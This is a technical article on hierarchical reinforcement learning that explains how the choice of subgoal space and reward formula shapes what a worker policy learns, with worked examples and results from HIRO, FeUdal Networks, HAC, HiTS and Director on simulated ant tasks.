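# Choosing the Space in Which Subgoals Are Specified in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

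## How a manager policy sets subgoals for a worker policy

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods split control of an agent, such as a simulated robot, between policies that work at different time scales. In the goal-conditioned version, a higher-level policy (the manager) periodically sets a subgoal, and a lower-level policy (the worker) receives reward for getting close to it. A subgoal is a point in some space. It may be a full set of sensor readings, a position on the floor, or a short vector that a neural network computes. The designer chooses that space, either directly or by deciding how to train the network.

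The representation φ maps each state to a point in the subgoal space. The manager acts only by picking points in this space, and the worker is rewarded for getting close to them. This makes φ awkward to choose, because it determines both which commands the manager can give and what the worker learns to do. If a designer drops a coordinate from φ, the manager can no longer specify it and the worker is no longer rewarded for matching it.

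There is no settled method for a manager to set a worker's subgoals. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good, or on which problems finding one helps.

### Reward, return and the trouble with sparse rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many time steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The textbook case assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but in practice "state" often means the agent's sensor readings, which can omit relevant information.

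The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With this γ, the agent looks ahead on the order of 100 steps. The same reward 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01.

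A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every state and action, so the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach the goal. Suppose reaching the goal takes twenty correct choices between two actions, and any mistake means failure. An agent that acts randomly succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until its first success it has no evidence that any action is better than another. Once it receives a reward, the learning algorithm still has to work out which of the earlier actions mattered, a problem known as credit assignment.

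A hierarchy can help with both difficulties. The agent explores by committing to a subgoal for many steps instead of varying its actions at random at each step, and the manager assigns credit to a few long segments instead of hundreds of single actions. Klissarov and colleagues add a third benefit, the reuse of skills in new tasks. They also note that a hierarchy never raises the best achievable return, since primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy, and that it may rule out the behavior that achieves this return. Its benefit is faster learning, but a split that fits the task badly can slow learning down.

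### The two-level loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a method whose basic loop many later systems share. The loop runs as follows, with the subgoal space written in general form.

1. The manager reads the current state and outputs a subgoal g, a list of numbers.
2. The worker reads the current state and g, and outputs an action. The environment moves to the next state s′ and pays the task reward.
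3. The worker receives its own reward, −D(φ(s′), g), where D is a distance. In the simplest case this is minus the straight-line distance between φ(s′) and g.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until c time steps have passed. The manager then receives the sum of the task rewards from those c steps and picks a new subgoal from the state the worker has reached.

The manager thus faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the actions are subgoals and each action lasts c steps. With c = 10, an episode of 500 steps contains only 50 manager decisions. HIRO uses a discount factor of 0.99 at both levels. Because the manager discounts once per decision, a reward at the end of the episode keeps about 0.6 of its value when discounted back to the start. For a flat agent, which discounts at every step, it would keep almost none. The worker gets feedback at every step, even if the agent has not yet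 reached the goal of the task.

In HIRO, the manager specifies each subgoal g as a displacement from the current state, such as "two meters further left", rather than as an absolute position. When the robot moves from state s to s′, a fixed rule updates the subgoal to g′ = s + g − s′ so that the target stays in the same place. The worker's reward is minus the length of s + g − s′, which is the remaining distance to the target.

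Both policies learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the training algorithm samples at random. Murphy explains that this lets the algorithm use each transition many times and breaks up the correlation between neighboring time steps. In a hierarchy, however, an old entry may record that subgoal g led to a certain outcome when the worker has since changed and would now respond to g differently. HIRO therefore relabels old entries with whichever of ten candidate subgoals would have made the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

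The main alternative to subgoals is the option, a temporally extended action that consists of a policy, a set of states in which it may start and a probability of stopping in each state. Options can express some skills that subgoals cannot, such as Murphy's example of driving in a circle, which has no end state. No choice of φ removes this limit if the worker's reward depends only on closeness to a fixed point.

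### What φ controls and what it leaves alone

In a second paper, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) study the choice of φ itself. They observe that although φ is a function of states, here it amounts to an abstraction of actions, because subgoals are the manager's actions. They also suggest treating a subgoal more as a label for a behavior than as a place to reach. The manager picks g in state s, and training the worker on its reward determines how it acts for the next c steps given that pair. They write this mapping from state and subgoal to behavior as Ψ. The choice of φ affects Ψ only indirectly, through the worker's reward.

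A small subgoal space makes the manager's search easier because it has few numbers to choose, but the space may contain no subgoal for a behavior the task needs. A large space can represent almost any subgoal, but the manager must choose every coordinate, and the worker loses reward for missing any of them. If the observation is an image, the manager has to output a target image. Even a 5 × 5 pixel image with three channels requires 75 numbers, while a floor position requires two.

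φ does not limit what the policies see. Both usually receive the full observation as input, whatever the subgoal space. A worker whose subgoals are floor positions still senses its joints and needs them to walk; it simply earns nothing for putting them in any particular pose.

### From feudal mazes to neural networks

The idea goes back at least to Hinton (1987) and Watkins (1989), who considered systems in which a manager's only choice is which task to set. Dayan and Hinton cited that work in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and built a hierarchy of such managers for a grid maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and gave every region its own manager. Managers at the middle levels had five commands: go to the neighboring region to the north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current region.

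The system used two principles, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out its command even if the command was a bad one, so lower levels can learn to carry out commands before the system has ever reached the final goal. Under information hiding, each manager receives state information only at the granularity of its own commands. HIRO keeps reward hiding but drops most of information hiding, since its manager receives the full observation.

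On a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state) but later overtook it. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system and advise caution in interpreting the learning curves. They also identified two problems with their approach, which remain more relevant than these results. Each sub-manager has to learn every command its manager might give, including useless ones, and a coarse description of the state can hide details that affect future outcomes, which can make the problem insoluble at the higher levels. Both problems concern the subgoal space, which the designers specified by hand.

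Deep learning made it possible to learn the space instead. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained a manager on Atari games and 3D mazes, with images as input. The manager sets each subgoal as a direction in a latent space that it learns from the task reward. The worker's subgoal reward is the average cosine similarity between each direction set over the last ten steps and the change in the latent state since that direction was set. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and that one direction stays meaningful across much of the space.

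Vezhnevets and colleagues made two other decisions in that system that are relevant to the choice of φ. They did not let the worker's training signal adjust the manager's subgoals, because the subgoals would have become internal variables with no meaning of their own. They also relaxed reward hiding by having the worker maximize the task reward plus a weighted subgoal reward, so that it could still learn when the subgoals were poor.

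In 2018, HIRO specified subgoals directly in the coordinates of the observation instead of using a learned representation φ, so the worker's reward was meaningful from the first step of training. The second paper by the same group used a learned φ again, but trained it on a separate objective derived from a bound on how much return the hierarchy can lose.

### The ant tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a few tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which a four-legged robot called the ant moves by applying torques to its joints. In the HIRO version, an episode lasts 500 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and the ant starts at or above the point (0, 0). The corridors are 8 units wide, and a trial succeeds if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last step.

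| Task | What the ant has to do | Test target | Is a block's position in the observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | Walk through a ⊃-shaped corridor to its far end | (0, 16) | There is no movable block |
| Ant Push | Go left around a large block, push it to the right, and walk on through the gap | (0, 19) | No |
| Ant Fall | Push a large block into a chasm and cross on top of it | (0, 27), at height 4.5 | No |
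| Ant Block Maze | Push a small block through a ⊃-shaped corridor | The end of the corridor, for the block | Yes |

In the first three tasks, the ant's reward at every step is minus its distance to the target. This reward is dense but misleading. In Ant Maze, the target is 16 units from the start in a straight line, but the path to it is 48 units long. At the first corner the ant is almost 23 units from the target, and it has to walk 32 units before it is any closer than when it started. In Ant Push, heading straight for the target pushes the block into the only way through. Nachum and colleagues found that a single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks.

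The possible subgoals also depend on what the ant observes. In the representation-learning paper by Nachum and colleagues, the basic observation consists of the ant's x and y position, its orientation, and the positions and orientations of its limbs. The observation includes the block's position and orientation only in Ant Block Maze and Ant Block, a simpler task set in an open room. Since φ is a function of the observation, no choice of φ can include the block's coordinates in the subgoals of Ant Push or Ant Fall, so the manager has to get the block moved by sending the ant to the right places. The paper also includes harder variants that replace the ant's x and y position with a 5 × 5 top-down image centered on the ant. One channel shows movable blocks, though each pixel is as wide as the corridor.

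### The candidate spaces

A raw-state space uses the environment's observations unchanged. A partial-state space keeps only some coordinates, such as x and y position. In a region-based space, each subgoal is a set of states, as in the feudal maze. Learned latent spaces come from a trained φ and usually have few dimensions. One way to train φ is to minimize a bound on suboptimality, the largest loss of expected return from acting through the subgoal space. Another is to train φ to produce slow features, which are functions of the state that change little from one time step to the next. Laplacian spaces take their coordinates from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which states are one step apart. Successor-representation spaces describe each state by the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. A designer can also take φ from an existing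 network built for another purpose, such as a pretrained model or a value function, which estimates the return from a state.

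## What the worker is rewarded for under a given subgoal space

Before training a worker, a designer can work out much of what it will learn, because the subgoal space and the reward formula together determine which outcomes earn more reward.

1. Write down φ, including the unit or scale of every coordinate.
2. Choose a subgoal g that the manager is likely to need, and find its preimage, the set of all states s with φ(s) = g.
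3. List a few states that miss g in different ways, compute the worker reward for each, and compare their order with the order the manager would want.

A subgoal's preimage is the set of states that count as reaching it exactly. The relative penalties for different misses depend on the distance function and the scale of the coordinates, so a designer can change them without changing which states count as exact hits.

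### Exact hits

If φ keeps only the ant's x and y position, the preimage of the subgoal (1, 0) contains every state in which the ant's body is at that point. The ant may be standing, lying on its back or running at full speed, and any block may be anywhere. All of these states earn a distance reward of 0, the maximum. If φ returns the whole observation, the preimage of a subgoal contains only the states that produce that exact observation. In Ant Push, these states can still differ in where the block is, because the observation omits the block's position.

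States in the same preimage earn the same immediate reward but may lead to different rewards later. An ant that runs through (1, 0) will have left it by the next step, and an ant on its back may never reach the next subgoal. A worker that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards therefore has some incentive to arrive in a usable state. It has no such incentive to preserve parts of the state that never affect its distance to a subgoal, even if they matter to the task.

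A subgoal's preimage can also be empty, as when the manager picks a position inside a wall or a latent vector that no observation produces. The worker reward is still defined in every state, so the worker learns to approach the attainable state closest to the subgoal under the chosen distance. Even when a subgoal is attainable, a worker in a continuous space almost never matches it exactly, so most rewards in training come from states near the subgoal.

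### How near misses rank

Suppose the subgoal is position (1, 0) with all eight joint angles at 0. Worker A stops at (0.9, 0) with every joint off by 0.3 radians. Worker B stops at (0.2, 0) with all its joint angles at 0. The worker with the smaller distance to the subgoal earns more reward.

| Space and distance | A's distance | B's distance | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y only, straight-line distance | 0.10 | 0.80 | A |
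| All ten coordinates, straight-line distance | 0.85 | 0.80 | B |
| The same, with joint angles multiplied by 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.80 | A |
| The same, with joint angles in degrees | 48.6 | 0.80 | B |
| All ten coordinates, largest single error | 0.30 | 0.80 | A |
| All ten coordinates, sum of the errors | 2.50 | 0.80 | B |

In the second row, A's distance is √(0.1² + 8 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.85. A does much better when only position is measured, but its eight modest joint errors combine to slightly more than one large position error.

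The last five rows all have the same preimages. Rescaling replaces φ(s) with Wφ(s) and g with Wg, where W is an invertible matrix, so Wφ(s) = Wg holds exactly when φ(s) = g. But the distance becomes ‖W(φ(s) − g)‖, which can change the order of near misses. In this example, multiplying the joint angles by about 0.94 is enough to make A and B tie. Multiplying them by 0 makes W non-invertible and reduces the space to the x, y space. With a multiplier just above 0, a hit still requires matching the full pose, but near misses are ranked almost exactly as they are in the x, y space.

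Whether A or B should earn more depends on the task. A needs to earn more when the manager is steering the ant through a maze, but B may need to when the manager needs a particular stance before a push.

The trade-off also shifts as the worker moves, from rewarding mostly travel at first to rewarding mostly posture near the end. In HIRO, the manager can request a change of up to 10 units in x and y but only up to 1 in each coordinate of the torso's orientation, and Nachum and colleagues combine all of these in one unweighted distance. Suppose the ant is 5 units short in x and wrong by 1 in one orientation coordinate. Walking one unit reduces the distance by 0.98, while fully correcting the orientation reduces it by only 0.10. When the ant is 0.5 units short, finishing the walk reduces the distance by 0.12, while correcting the orientation reduces it by 0.62.

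The distance function matters as well as the scale. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), which tests planning with learned models of physical environments, counts a two-joint arm as successful if the larger of its two joint errors is below 10 degrees. Extra accuracy in one joint therefore cannot make up for an error in the other. For a sliding puck, it uses straight-line distance with a limit of 3 cm, which allows a larger error in y when the error in x is small.

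### Near misses in learned spaces

The coordinates of a learned space have no units to inspect, so the designer has to check which states the space places close together. In a robot experiment in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), for example, the planner looked for movements that would bring the camera image closer to an image of a successful outcome. With pixel distance, it matched the arm's position in the example image but did not perform the task. It made the same mistake with distance between learned image features.

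*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) describes a similar bias in a latent space learned from images. Cosine similarity to a goal image rewards matching the whole image, including both the robot and the objects. This suits tasks where the agent directly controls most of the pixels, such as moving the robot's body into a pose. The paper also trains a network to estimate how many time steps separate two states and uses that estimate as an alternative distance.

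A larger network may not give a better ranking. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) used the internal states of a recurrent world model (a network that predicts future observations and rewards) as subgoals. They suspect that the network has more dimensions than it needs, so similar situations may not lie close together. In simple environments, learning was slightly faster when they converted the states back into observations and compared those instead. Shrinking the state is not an easy fix, because the model's predictions depend strongly on its capacity.

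Swapping one generic formula for another may not help either. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared scoring by cosine and by squared straight-line distance over 421 matched goal settings. Four of the five encoders, the networks that turn images into latent vectors, had the same planning range under both scores, and the fifth had a shorter range with squared distance. Both scores compare a short trajectory with a target state without estimating whether the agent can reach it.

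### A success threshold

Instead of paying for every reduction in distance, the designer can set a tolerance ε:

r = 0 if d(φ(s′), g) ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise.

*DISCOVER* (2025) defines the states that satisfy a goal as a set of this kind, and notes that d may depend on only some parts of the state, such as position. The set is a thickened version of the preimage. All states inside it earn one reward and all states outside it earn another, so the reward doesn't depend on how far the worker misses. In the two-worker example, a tolerance of 0.82 on straight-line distance over all ten coordinates accepts B and rejects A, while a tolerance of 0.35 on each coordinate separately does the opposite.

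Thresholds also make the overall scale of φ matter. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change how the distance reward ranks near misses, but with a fixed ε it halves the error the worker may make. If the outputs of a learned φ grew during training, the allowed error would therefore shrink even though ε stayed the same.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) used this reward in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), with hand-set tolerances. An attempt ends when the worker arrives or runs out of steps. Since an untrained worker rarely arrives, HAC also stores copies of past transitions with the original subgoal replaced by a state the worker did reach, so the stored data always includes some successes. HAC learned better than HIRO on three simulated tasks, but the two methods also differ in how they reuse old experience, so the comparison does not isolate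 the effect of the reward.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) introduces another variant, HiTS, in which the manager specifies both a subgoal and the number of steps until the worker should be there. The worker earns 1 if it is within tolerance of the subgoal at that moment and 0 otherwise.

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the width of the tolerance matters. They took the tolerances that the original developers had tuned, multiplied them by factors from 0.25 to 4, and measured the success rate on the whole task near the end of training, averaged over five runs.

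| Method and task | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | Original | × 2 | × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, Drawbridge | 97.5% | 60.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| HiTS, Drawbridge | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| HiTS, Platforms | 66.8% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| HAC, UR5Reacher | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.1% |

In Drawbridge, a ship that cannot brake has to pass under a bridge just as it opens. In Platforms, the agent has to synchronize two moving platforms, and in UR5Reacher, a robot arm only has to reach a location. On UR5Reacher, the width hardly matters until it reaches four times the original, whereas on Drawbridge, HAC works at some widths and fails at others. Results on Platforms vary a great deal between runs (the standard deviation at the original width is 35 percentage points), so only the drop at the largest width stands out.

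Bortkiewicz and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that the worker never succeeds and learns nothing if the tolerance is too narrow, and learns to be imprecise if it is too wide. They propose setting each coordinate's tolerance to a quantile of the worker's recent errors, so that the tolerance tightens as the worker improves. HAC's success rate on Drawbridge rose from 10.8% to 98.5% with the 0.1 quantile but fell to 2.4% with the median. No single quantile was best on every task, so the designer still has to tune it.

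Subgoals with more coordinates are also harder to satisfy. If a worker gets each coordinate within tolerance 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it satisfies a two-coordinate subgoal in 64% of attempts and a ten-coordinate subgoal in 11%.

### Absolute and relative targets

With an absolute target, g is a point in the subgoal space and the worker's reward is −‖φ(s′) − g‖. With a relative target, as in HIRO, the reward is −‖φ(s₀) + g − φ(s′)‖, where s₀ is the state in which the manager chose g. Until the manager chooses again, this equals the absolute reward for the target φ(s₀) + g, so both rewards are unaffected by the same parts of the state and rank near misses in the same way.

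The meaning of g depends on the choice of subgoal space. The preimage of an absolute subgoal is always the same set of states, while the preimage of a relative subgoal such as "two units to the left" depends on where the worker starts. This lets the worker reuse one behavior throughout a maze. Relative subgoals work less well for coordinates with hard limits, because a subgoal such as bending a joint by another half radian has an empty preimage if the joint is already near its stop.

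The manager and the worker can represent a subgoal in different forms. In Schiewer and colleagues' system, the manager outputs an absolute state, and the program converts it into a difference from the current state before passing it to the worker.

### Directional targets

In FeUdal Networks, the manager sets a new direction g at every time step, and the worker's cosine reward at step t, written as a formula, is

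r = (1/c) Σ cos(φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t−i}), g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1, …, c.

Here cos(a, b) is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Cosine similarity does not measure how far the worker moves. For the direction (1, 0), a movement of (0.01, 0) scores 1, while (5, 1) scores 0.98. Every state along that direction from the starting point earns the maximum score, so the worker has no single target at which to stop. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) applies the same idea to the hidden state of a reasoning network and illustrates this problem with a worker that drifts past a subgoal held for eight steps. In FeUdal Networks, the worker also receives the task reward, which gives it a reason to move farther, and the manager's frequent updates can correct its course.

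The evidence on directional subgoals appears to conflict. Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced the directions in FeUdal Networks with absolute goals, adjusted the reward to match, and got significantly worse results. Nachum and colleagues made nearly the opposite change, replacing HIRO's distance reward with the cosine reward from FeUdal Networks. The success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.16 on Ant Maze, from 0.92 to 0.06 on Ant Push and from 0.66 to 0.07 on Ant Fall. On Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, the average score fell from 3.02 to 0.85.

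These results are compatible because HIRO's goals are relative too. Relative goals worked better than absolute ones in the FeUdal Networks experiment, and the HIRO experiment showed that relative goals work better when they specify a distance as well as a direction. HIRO's worker also receives no task reward that could make up for a missing distance.

Cosine similarity can also compare the latent state itself with the goal, instead of comparing a movement with a direction. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, considered several such rewards for Director, a system whose subgoals are vectors of 1,024 numbers from a learned world model. Plain cosine similarity encourages the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement is enough to point toward any goal. They therefore used a variant that they call max-cosine:

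r = (g·φ(s′)) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖φ(s′)‖.

A small example with the goal (2, 0) shows how the formulas differ.

| Latent state reached | Minus distance | Cosine | Inner product g·φ(s′) | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), an exact hit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 0.89 | 4 | 0.80 |
| (0.1, 0) | −1.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| (4, 0) | −2 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |

Cosine similarity gives three of the four states the maximum reward. The inner product gives the highest reward to the state that overshoots the goal, and the second coordinate has no effect on it because the goal has a 0 there. Only negative distance and max-cosine reward the state that matches the goal exactly more than the other three.

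In Director's tests, max-cosine and two versions of the inner product all performed well, and minus distance did substantially worse. Hafner and colleagues suggest that with inner products, setting a goal coordinate to 0 makes the reward ignore that coordinate, whereas a distance reward still requires the worker to match the 0. With max-cosine, the coordinate is ignored only while the state vector is at most as long as the goal vector, which is why (2, 1) loses reward in the table. Distance outperformed cosine in HIRO, where the space consists of physical positions and angles, so neither formula is better in general.

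### Reward at every step or only at the end

Even with φ, g and the distance fixed, the timing of the reward changes which behavior earns the most. Suppose a subgoal is 1 unit away and c = 10. Worker C is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 units away after its first three steps, and then stays at 0.1. Worker D moves 0.1 units closer per step and reaches the subgoal at step 10. Their undiscounted total rewards are as follows.

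| Reward | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Minus distance at every step | −1.9 | −4.5 |
| Minus distance at step 10 only | −0.1 | 0 |
| −1 per step until within 0.15 | −2 | −8 |
| 1 if within 0.05 at step 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding the worker at every step encourages it to get close to the subgoal early, even if its final position is less accurate. This also penalizes each step of a detour around an obstacle. Rewarding the worker only at the end places no constraint on the route, so it may take the detour, wait, or wander, as long as it finishes in the right place. But it then gets one reward per subgoal instead of ten, which makes it harder to learn which actions helped.

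A third option is to reward the change in distance, d_{t−1} − d_t, at every step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the worker gets frequent feedback but has the same preferences as if it were rewarded only at the end. This equivalence holds only if moving away is penalized as much as moving closer is rewarded. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains a robot arm to reach around pillars, uses max(0, d_{t−1} − d_t) instead, so that detours carry no extra penalty. On its own, that term would reward a worker for moving back and forth forever. The paper adds a reward of minus the distance at every step and a one-time bonus for coming within 3 cm of the goal, both of which discourage this.

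Early arrival is a problem when other things in the environment move. Gürtler and colleagues give the example of returning a tennis ball, where the racket has to be in the right place at the right time. If the worker receives −1 per step until arrival, a sequence of subgoals that produces the right timing stops working once the worker learns to reach them faster, and the manager has to find a new one. Their method, HiTS, uses a timed reward that removes the incentive to be early. It learned three tasks with moving elements on which earlier subgoal methods found no stable solution. In HIRO the manager always waits c steps, so faster arrival does not make the next subgoal come sooner, but the worker still earns more by arriving early and staying close.

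Rewards at every step can also encourage the worker to end the episode. If the reward is minus the distance to the subgoal, an ant stuck 2 units away loses 2 points per step until the episode ends. Schiewer and colleagues describe this effect with minus distance. With positive similarity rewards, they found that workers instead avoided states that end the episode, often even when the subgoal was one of them. Of HIRO's four tasks, only Ant Gather ends when the ant falls, so it is the only one where the ant can avoid further negative rewards by falling.

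Their remedy was to hide the environment's end-of-episode signal from the worker and end each practice attempt once the worker came close enough to the subgoal. This also stopped workers from jittering around a subgoal they had already reached, which had lowered the quality of the training data. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) limits the incentive to linger by letting the worker collect its threshold reward only once per trajectory.

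## Using the raw observation as the subgoal space

The simplest subgoal space is the observation space itself, with φ(s) = s, so the manager outputs a list of numbers in the same format as the sensor readings.

In the 2018 HIRO paper, Nachum and colleagues justify this choice mainly by its generality. They concede that some coordinates, such as the ant's position, make more natural subgoals than others, but they want a method that works on a new robot without a hand-designed goal space. Raw goals also give the worker useful feedback right away, whereas a learned φ is arbitrary at first, so closeness to a subgoal means little until φ has been trained.

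A complete observation also contains everything the agent can perceive, so the manager can set as a subgoal any state it can distinguish from the others.

### HIRO's test against a learned space

To test the choice, Nachum and colleagues replaced parts of HIRO with their counterparts from FeUdal Networks. To learn a subgoal space, they added a small neural network that embeds the observation. Both policies took the embedding as input, the manager set subgoals in the embedding space, and the worker's reward depended on distances in that space. The table gives the performance of the best policy within 10 million training steps, averaged over 10 random seeds. Ant Gather scores are the number of apples minus the number of bombs, and the other columns are success rates.

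| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO with raw goals | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| HIRO with a learned representation | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIRO with FeUdal Networks' way of training the manager | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| HIRO with both changes and the cosine reward | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned representation never succeeded on the three navigation tasks. The Ant Gather result is less certain, because HIRO's score there has a standard error of 1.49, about half the gap between the two versions.

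These results are good evidence for raw goals on these tasks but weaker evidence against learned spaces in general. The official FeUdal Networks code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues wrote their own versions of its components and left out its recurrent memory. The version in the third row kept raw goals and still scored 0 on Ant Maze, so a zero can have a cause other than the subgoal space.

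Training time may also matter. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the original agent of Vezhnevets and colleagues had far more than 10 million steps to learn its subgoal space. It solved the first room within 200 million observations and eventually scored up to 2,600 points.

### Why the task reward leaves a space under-defined

In their 2019 follow-up paper, Nachum and colleagues tried end-to-end learning again. The manager took φ(s) as input, and they trained φ using only the gradients of the manager's reinforcement learning objective. Except in a simple maze with a point mass instead of an ant, the learned subgoals again performed far worse than x, y subgoals. Nachum and colleagues call a space learned this way under-defined, meaning that it may contain no subgoal for some of the subtasks the manager needs.

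φ supplies the manager's input and also determines the worker's reward, but the gradient reaches φ only through the manager's input. Suppose one version of φ outputs (x, y) and another outputs (x, y/100). The manager's network can recover the position from either by adjusting its weights, so the task reward does little to favor one over the other. But in the second space, missing the subgoal by 8 units in y, the full width of a corridor, lowers the worker's reward by only 0.08 instead of 8.

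A representation can also predict return well while discarding information the worker needs to choose an action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent that steps left or right along a line of integers. If the representation φ takes the current state s and the goal g and outputs only the distance |s − g|, that is enough to compute the optimal value. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right both map to 1, so the worker cannot tell which way to go.

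Training φ to increase the worker's distance reward would not solve the problem, because a φ that maps every state to the same point lets the worker earn the maximum reward without moving. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided such trivial solutions by treating the latent states as fixed when they trained the manager's directions. They also tested a version in which they trained the manager's outputs directly with the worker's gradients and used no subgoal reward, and it performed significantly worse.

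End-to-end learning has worked better with a different training signal. Hyeon and colleagues study the offline setting, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories. They start from HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning), a 2023 method that learns φ while training a value function and then freezes φ. They instead train φ jointly with the worker to predict the recorded actions, giving more weight to actions that made progress toward the goal.

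An oracle planner supplied the subgoals so that the worker could be tested separately from the manager. On tasks that involve moving cubes, the worker with the action-trained φ succeeded much more often than the one with the value-trained φ. The value function usually correctly ranked later states on an optimal trajectory above earlier ones, so poor value estimates do not explain the gap.

Hyeon and colleagues call a representation action-sufficient if

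I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where Z = φ(S, G).

Here I is conditional mutual information, A is the optimal action, G the goal and S the state. The condition means that, given S and Z, the full goal adds no information about which action to take. If the mutual information is above zero, the worker cannot match the optimal policy exactly, however much data or training it gets. Raw goals meet the condition automatically because Z is the goal itself, whereas a compressed φ must be trained to meet it.

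The failures of 2018 and 2019 are therefore evidence against learning φ from the task reward alone, not against training it jointly with a policy. In this offline setting, recorded actions provide a training signal at every step, and each subgoal still corresponds to a real state later in the trajectory. The benefit varies, however. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the policy losses train φ on maze tasks, but reports only a slight improvement.

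### How raw HIRO's goals are

In HIRO's navigation tasks, the agent observes positions, velocities, the current time step and the location of the target, but the subgoals contain only the torso's position and orientation and the angles of the limbs. The worker therefore does not have to match a time step, which it cannot influence. However, the manager cannot specify the speed at which the ant should arrive.

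Nachum and colleagues used prior knowledge in other ways too. They limited the requested change in height to 0.5 units and took the limits for the limbs from the robot's model file. They also set x and y to zero in the worker's input, so the worker receives how far it still has to go but not its position in the maze.

The 2019 paper describes HIRO's position-only subgoals as "a type of oracle". On tasks without images, they performed about as well as subgoals made up of x and y alone. HIRO shows that a worker can handle a full set of joint targets in addition to a position, but not that a designer can use any observation unchanged as the subgoal space.

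### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

In Levy and colleagues' Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), every level below the top can receive any state as its goal. In their ant example, the state includes joint positions and joint velocities. With three levels, the top policy outputs a state for the middle policy to reach, and the middle policy outputs a nearer state for the bottom one.

Using states as subgoals also lets HAC relabel the manager's past transitions, not only the worker's. If the manager sets state A as the subgoal and the worker ends up in state B, HAC stores the transition as if the manager had chosen B. The manager can then learn which sequences of states lead to the task's goal before the worker can reliably reach those states.

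This relabeling only shows the manager subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager may overestimate the value of subgoals that are too far away to reach within the worker's limit of H steps. Most points in a large state space are that far away. HAC therefore tests 30% of subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without exploration noise, and the manager receives a reward of −H if the worker misses the subgoal. When Levy and colleagues removed these tests, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals.

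Setting HAC's tolerances by hand also requires some of the design work that using raw states was meant to avoid. For example, a very wide tolerance on a velocity has almost the same effect as leaving that velocity out of the subgoal space.

### Where raw goals fail

The 2019 paper includes a baseline that uses the whole observation, including velocities, as the subgoal. Outside the point-mass maze, it performed far worse than x, y subgoals. The contrast with HIRO suggests that leaving out the velocities mattered a great deal. Elsewhere, Nachum and colleagues cite joint velocities as an example of readings that vary widely but may not matter to the task.

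Images make the problem worse. In the image versions of the ant tasks, the manager must specify a destination as the 75 pixel values that the ant would observe there. A 64 × 64 color image would require 12,288 values. Most lists of pixel values match no view of the maze, so these subgoals have empty preimages. HIRO's original goals performed much worse on these tasks than on the versions with coordinates.

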